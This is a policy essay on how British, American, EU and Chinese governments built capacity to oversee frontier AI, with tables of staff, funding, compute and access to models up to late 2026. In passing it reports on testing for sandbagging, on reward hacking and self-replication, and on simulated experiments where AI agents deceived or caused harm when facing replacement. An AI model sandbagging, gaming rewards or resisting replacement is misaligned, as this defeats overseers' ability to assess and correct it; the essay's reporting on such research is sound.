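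Political groups also began spending money to oppose AI safety rules. *The Influence Machine*, a newsletter article that cites federal election filings, reports that Think Big, part of a political network called Leading the Future, spent more than $4.4 million against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state AI safety law and was running for Congress. This spending came too late to explain the change of January 2025, but it could make the change last if other politicians conclude that supporting safety rules would hurt them politically.

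### Ranking the causes

| Case | Most important | Next | Minor or unproven | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2021 | Researchers and donors | Security agencies, then progress in AI | Ministers, company heads | Moderate |
| Britain, 2023 | Sunak and his advisers | The models, then researchers, then company heads | Security agencies | Fairly high for first place, low for the order after it |
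| United States, 2023 | The models | Security officials, then researchers and donors | Company heads, individual ministers | Low |
| United States, 2025 | The new president and his advisers | Rivalry with China, then company heads | The models, researchers and donors | High for first place |
| European Union | The models, acting on a draft law | Researchers | Company heads, security, individual leaders | Moderate |
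| China | The models | Scientists and security specialists, then rivalry | Foreign donors and company heads | Low |

The ranking is based on what made each government's response different. In Britain, Sunak ranks above the models because nearly every government had access to ChatGPT, although he probably would not have called a summit without the models. If the ranking were instead about why so many governments took up the subject in 2023 rather than 2019, the models would come first everywhere.

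Confidence is low for the United States in 2023 because the likely causes all pushed policy in the same direction. Within a few months, Biden's officials saw GPT-4, had colleagues from donor-funded centres, met company heads and worried about China. Britain's ranking below first place is uncertain because the government has not published the advice that Sunak received between the White Paper and the meeting on 24 May. If those papers showed that the intelligence agency GCHQ had pressed for action in April, the security agencies would move up. Emran Mian, a senior official in the technology department, told MPs that the head of GCHQ sat on the taskforce's advisory board, which hints at such pressure.

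## Whether early dismissal left governments unprepared

Rishi Sunak decided to act on frontier AI in 2023, more than six years after the White House concluded that fears about general AI should hardly affect policy. A government that had spent those years hiring specialists and tracking the technology would have been better prepared. But governments could also have lacked specialists for reasons unrelated to their views on general AI, such as civil service pay. They probably lost years of monitoring and safety research by dismissing general AI early, but this does much less to explain why companies still control the models and most of the computing power.

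### What governments had in early 2023

Policy capacity has six parts: expert staff, money, computing power, access to models, legal powers and regular monitoring. Britain has been the most open about how few expert staff it had. The Frontier AI Taskforce reported that when Ian Hogarth arrived in June 2023, the technology department employed about 1,500 civil servants, only one of them a frontier AI researcher. That researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had three years' experience in the field and had paused a PhD to join in April. The department therefore seems to have had no frontier AI researchers in the first three months of 2023, though the intelligence agencies may have had some.

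Britain also had no agreement with the leading developers on access to their models, and no law written for them. The new taskforce turned to the data science team in Downing Street for computing infrastructure.

The United States had more to build on. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary guide to managing AI risks in January 2023, and the Department of Energy ran some of the world's fastest computers. But no federal body was responsible for testing frontier models. In May 2023, Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the national security commission on AI, said of the technology that "there's no one in the government who could get it right". The EU had a draft law but no AI Office yet to enforce it.

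### What they had in late 2026

The entries below come from different dates, so they show rough size rather than a precise ranking.

| Part of capacity | Britain | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert staff | More than 30 technical researchers by May 2024, and more since | A very small centre with no permanent head | A planned 140 or more in the AI Office, many of them not technical |
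| Money | An extra £120 million for the institute in October 2026 | About $10 million for the institute in 2024 | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Computing power | A £1.5 billion programme, shared with universities | National laboratories' supercomputers | Shared public supercomputers |
| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary | Officials can demand it |
| Legal powers over frontier models | No dedicated law | No federal duty to test | Fines, restrictions and recalls |
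| Regular monitoring | Public analysis of trends since December 2025 | The centre no longer publishes its research | Reports from companies |

Britain built its team quickly. After 11 weeks the taskforce's researchers had 50 years' combined experience of frontier AI, and by the end of October Hogarth (2023) put the total at 150. Combined years are a crude measure, because ten beginners can have the same total as one veteran. Headcount is more informative, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) reports more than 30 technical researchers. The Commission said the same month that its AI Office would employ over 140 people, but they include lawyers, economists and administrators, and the office promotes AI as well as regulating it.

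The British institute had tested more than 30 models by December 2025, its director wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025). That is a little over one a month since testing began in November 2023. But in February 2026 Lord Leong told the Lords that the institute had run "more than 30 such tests" in the previous couple of months (Hansard). Both statements could be right, since one model may go through many tests. But because the number is the same, whoever briefed him may have mistaken the total for recent work, so Beaumont's figure is safer to use.

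Britain has committed far more money than the United States. In 2023 the British government announced £100 million for the taskforce, as it told the UK Parliament, while the American institute had about $10 million for 2024. The comparison is rough, because the British sum was not for a single year and the taskforce also had to help the public sector adopt AI. Still, the British economy is about an eighth the size of the American one. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the British institute. This is probably part of the £500 million that Downing Street later said the Budget had provided for testing frontier AI, cyber defence, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, so adding the two figures would probably count the £120 million twice.

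The American centre has been much less stable. It has changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). In November the Associated Press described it as a "tiny" division that still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, 2026). The centre may be doing more classified work, but nobody outside can judge the quality of that work.

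Congress would have to act to put the centre on a more secure footing. In June a House committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte to put the centre into law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A committee vote is an early step, and even if the bill became law, Congress would have to appropriate the money separately.

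Britain can study and adapt large models on its own supercomputer, but could not keep up with the companies that train them. The taskforce helped to set up Isambard-AI, a public machine in Bristol with 5,448 advanced Nvidia chips. Each chip can do roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision developers use for training, and a real training run might use 40 percent of that. At that rate, the machine could reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in about 53 days if nobody else used it. Reaching the old American threshold of 10^26 would take nearly a year and a half.

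Even testing is getting expensive. In July 2026 the institute warned that cheap tests can understate how dangerous a model is to computer networks, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026)). Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of breaking into a system on each independent attempt. A tester who pays for ten attempts has only about a 10 percent chance of seeing it succeed, and will probably report that it can't, while an attacker who pays for 500 will almost certainly get in. A government with a small budget may therefore get the wrong answer even from a well-designed test.

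### Did work on present risks build this capacity?

In 2016 the White House expected governments to build the capacity to handle distant risks mainly by addressing milder risks that were already visible, while also funding research on longer-term capabilities.

NIST is good evidence for this theory. It had tested face recognition software since 2000, and an agency doing such work learns to keep its test data from developers, treat competitors alike and publish comparable scores. That made it an obvious home for an AI safety institute when officials needed one in 2023. This also provided some continuity, because NIST's director, Arvind Raman, could take over when Fall resigned. NIST still uses this method to test newer systems. In July 2026 it announced a platform that grades models in selected areas with exclusive data, as Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*.

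The EU provides even better evidence, although the White House didn't have it in mind. EU legislators were already debating a bill on present risks when ChatGPT arrived. Without that bill, they would probably have started work on the most capable models years later.

However, some of the necessary skills had no counterpart in earlier work. Beaumont writes that the British institute built a benchmark for early signs of self-replication and tried out ways to detect "sandbagging", where a model performs below its real ability during a test. Face recognition programs don't do this, so decades of testing them gave officials no practice in detecting it. The taskforce hired people with the new skills from companies and specialist groups, including DeepMind, Microsoft and Redwood Research. British regulators had by then spent years on data protection and medical devices, but that work had not given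 the department a team that could examine GPT-4.

The taskforce also had to obtain access to language models through the prime minister's personal dealings with three companies, because the models did not need approval. A medical device regulator, by contrast, can refuse to approve a device until its maker supplies the evidence.

The 2016 theory therefore worked for institutions and, in Europe, for law, but not for specialist skills or access. However, governments never fully tried it, because the American research plan reserved no money for long-term safety, although researchers had asked for some at the time. Ian Goodfellow, then at OpenAI, told the White House that public funding could help researchers address the problem of giving AI its users' values "early rather than trying to react to serious problems after they occur" (response reproduced by MIRI).

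The lack of early safety research may turn out to be the most serious omission. A government can hire testers in 11 weeks, but it can't use safety methods that haven't been developed. In November 2026 the British institute wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", with no reliable evidence that they would be adequate for substantially more capable systems (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026)). Six more years of well-funded research might not have solved the problem, but this was the work that most needed an early start.

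### The fate of the milestones

In 2016 the White House asked a subcommittee to watch for milestones on the way to general AI, but no public report from it is known. The closest is a November 2019 progress report on federal AI research, which describes what agencies had funded rather than how near general AI was. Some reports may have stayed private, since they were meant for senior officials. But the administration that asked for them left office three months later, and the White House science office then had no confirmed director for almost two years.

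The work would not have been expensive. The officials suggested surveying experts often enough to detect changes in opinion, running forecasting tournaments with prizes for accuracy, and analysing trends in publications and patents.

The surveys would have given governments little warning, however. In the 2016 survey that The Entrepreneurs Network cited against the Lords, researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by about 2061. The research group AI Impacts asked much the same question in 2022, and the answer was about 2060. The date moved up to 2047 only in the next survey, in late 2023, when ChatGPT had been out for almost a year.

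Comparing actual systems with the list of milestones would have worked better. By 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 could pick up many new language tasks from a few examples, which was clear progress on the transfer learning milestone. Officials could have noticed this progress without secret access. In January 2021, John Thornhill, a *Financial Times* journalist, told the Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning about playing with GPT-3, and called its ability to produce plausible text "quite phenomenal".

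Regular public monitoring by a government came much later. The UK AI Security Institute published its first public analysis of trends, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025, nine years after the White House had recommended something similar. The report was based on two years of tests.

### Was dismissal the cause?

The claim is that governments thought general AI was distant, so they did not hire people or set up monitoring, which left them able to do little when AI advanced. If so, a government that took the risk seriously earlier should have been better prepared. Comparing Britain with the United States is a rough test, because the British government acknowledged the risk in 2021, while the White House had deferred it in 2016.

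The British case counts against the simplest version of the claim that early dismissal left governments unprepared. Ministers promised to take non-aligned general AI seriously, but their department did not hire its first known frontier researcher until nineteen months later. By then they had delivered standards and policy papers, but there was no visible team to assess the risk. Acknowledging a risk is evidently not enough to create the capacity to deal with it without a budget and someone who wants results.

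Britain has moved ahead of the United States in preparing for general AI since 2023, and its 2021 strategy may deserve some credit for making the subject respectable. But later decisions explain the gap more directly. Sunak gave the taskforce money and authority, and the Labour governments that followed kept its successor. In Washington, President Trump revoked Biden's order and shifted the institute's focus to standards and innovation. The decision to defer the subject in 2016 can hardly explain why the United States built some capacity in 2023 and later gave up part of it.

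Pay is another alternative explanation for governments' difficulty in recruiting AI researchers. The Frontier AI Taskforce wrote in its second report that its hardest challenge was persuading leading researchers to join the government, because their pay had "ballooned" and the best AI organisations also offered more prestige and more to learn. A government that firmly believed in general AI would have had the same difficulty. But pay and early dismissal are partly connected, because a government that had started hiring in 2017 would have faced lower salaries and fewer competitors.

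Of the reasons governments were unprepared, companies' control of models and computing power has the least to do with early dismissal of general AI. Even if a government had worried about general AI since 2016, OpenAI could still have refused to share GPT-4 with it. The government would then have needed a law to compel access or a frontier model of its own, and taking the risk seriously would not by itself have produced either. The EU obtained legal powers without ever having an official view on when general AI would arrive.

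These two cases show only that acknowledging the risk was not enough. No government both accepted the risk in 2016 and funded a response, so the effect of doing both is unknown. The countries also differ in how easily their leaders can act, since a British prime minister with a majority can set up an institute in months, while an American president needs Congress for lasting money. Their positions were not complete opposites either, because American research plans included long-term safety from the start. The United States also has large security agencies that test AI in secret, so its real capacity may exceed the published figures.

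It is still reasonable to blame early dismissal for some of the gap in preparation. That explanation is strongest for measures such as monitoring, which needed few resources and which officials could have done on their own. A forecast of "at least decades" gave nobody a reason to check the milestones in any particular year.

### Rules for the wrong technology

Some would say that governments were lucky to have waited. In 2016 the most impressive systems learned to play games by trial and error, and the American research plan included concerns about AI that might rewrite its own software. Legislators acting on those examples might have required licenses for game-playing agents and robots. A program that predicts the next word would have looked harmless to them, so their rules would have burdened everyone else without covering it.

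In 2021 Stephen Cave, the director of a Cambridge centre on the future of intelligence, gave the Lords committee an analogy that supports this argument. He said that a committee on the risks of steam engines 200 years ago might have written rules about exploding boilers and hands caught in gears, but would have missed the industrialisation of warfare, the growth of cities and the rise of communism and fascism.

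The EU's experience shows that early dismissal can leave governments unprepared, since the Commission's first draft of the AI Act did not adequately provide for general-purpose models. But legislators corrected this before the Act passed, so a law drafted on wrong assumptions can be fixed.

The objection is also much stronger against writing rules early than against hiring staff or funding research early. A specialist hired in 2017 to study game-playing agents could have switched to language models, as many company researchers did. Some of the same problems also occur in language models, whose developers still struggle with reward hacking, one of the topics Nick Bostrom asked the White House to fund in 2016.

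Cave recommended starting from outcomes, such as the collapse of vital infrastructure or civil unrest, and then asking which technologies made them more likely. A government could have done that in 2016 without guessing which kind of AI would succeed. Beard, who gave evidence beside Cave, said Britain did not do so partly because its national risk assessment gave most attention to attacks, some to accidents and very little to risks that build up across a whole system.

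### Dependence on companies in late 2026

Britain now has one of the most experienced testing teams of any government, but the team still relies on companies inviting it to test their systems. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) states that Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. Burnham also wants the G20 to agree that independent experts can check how developers manage risks, but has not announced a British law requiring such checks.

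In the same week, Burnham phoned Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis to ask what they were seeing in their own research. The institute had warned that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that this had brought self-improvement without human involvement "a lot closer in recent months". Much of that work happens inside the companies, and tests of finished models may not reveal it, so a prime minister who wants to know how far it has gone has to ask the people doing it.

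Some of the new money increases this dependence. In October the Treasury promised £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, with up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. These credits are prepaid use of the companies' models and, at the prices the companies charge, could be worth twice the public contribution. The Treasury presented the package as a way to cut dependence on other countries. The credits will let the laboratory do more, but they will also give two American firms some influence over whether it can keep working.

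American officials depend on companies for some of the tests of AI models as well as for the models themselves. In October 2026 the company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark to help agencies judge the chemical risks of AI models. It was the first benchmark from Scale's partnership with CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Working with a specialist firm is sensible for a small centre like CAISSI, provided that its own staff can tell a good benchmark from a poor one. The centre also faces pressure from within the government. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its officials belong to an independent division of the Commerce Department but have been reporting informally to a White House office at that office's request. Staff who answer to political advisers may find it harder to publish a result that embarrasses the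 administration or a company it favours.

Outside testing of AI models is not yet fully independent of developers. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) overstates the problem when it argues that safety claims about AI still rest "entirely" on evaluations by the companies or by vendors they choose, because the British and American institutes also test some models. But the institutes test by agreement with the developer, who therefore still has a say in what they examine.

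IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* (November 2026) makes a similar case. The news story covers a report it credits to India Narrative, a news and commentary site, so the report is an argument from public facts rather than an audit or official inquiry. The report argues that the US lead in AI will rest on companies' assurances until the government can assess advanced systems itself. It cites September's voluntary accord and experiments in which some AI agents acted deceptively or harmfully when they faced conflicting goals or replacement. The experiments were simulations, as the story acknowledges, and do not show that systems in use behave this way, but the point about assurances does not depend on them.

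The same story reports that during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on superintelligence and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. American officials could report an incident only if they knew about it. If it began inside a company's laboratory, the company would probably know first, and no federal law written for frontier AI requires it to tell the government.
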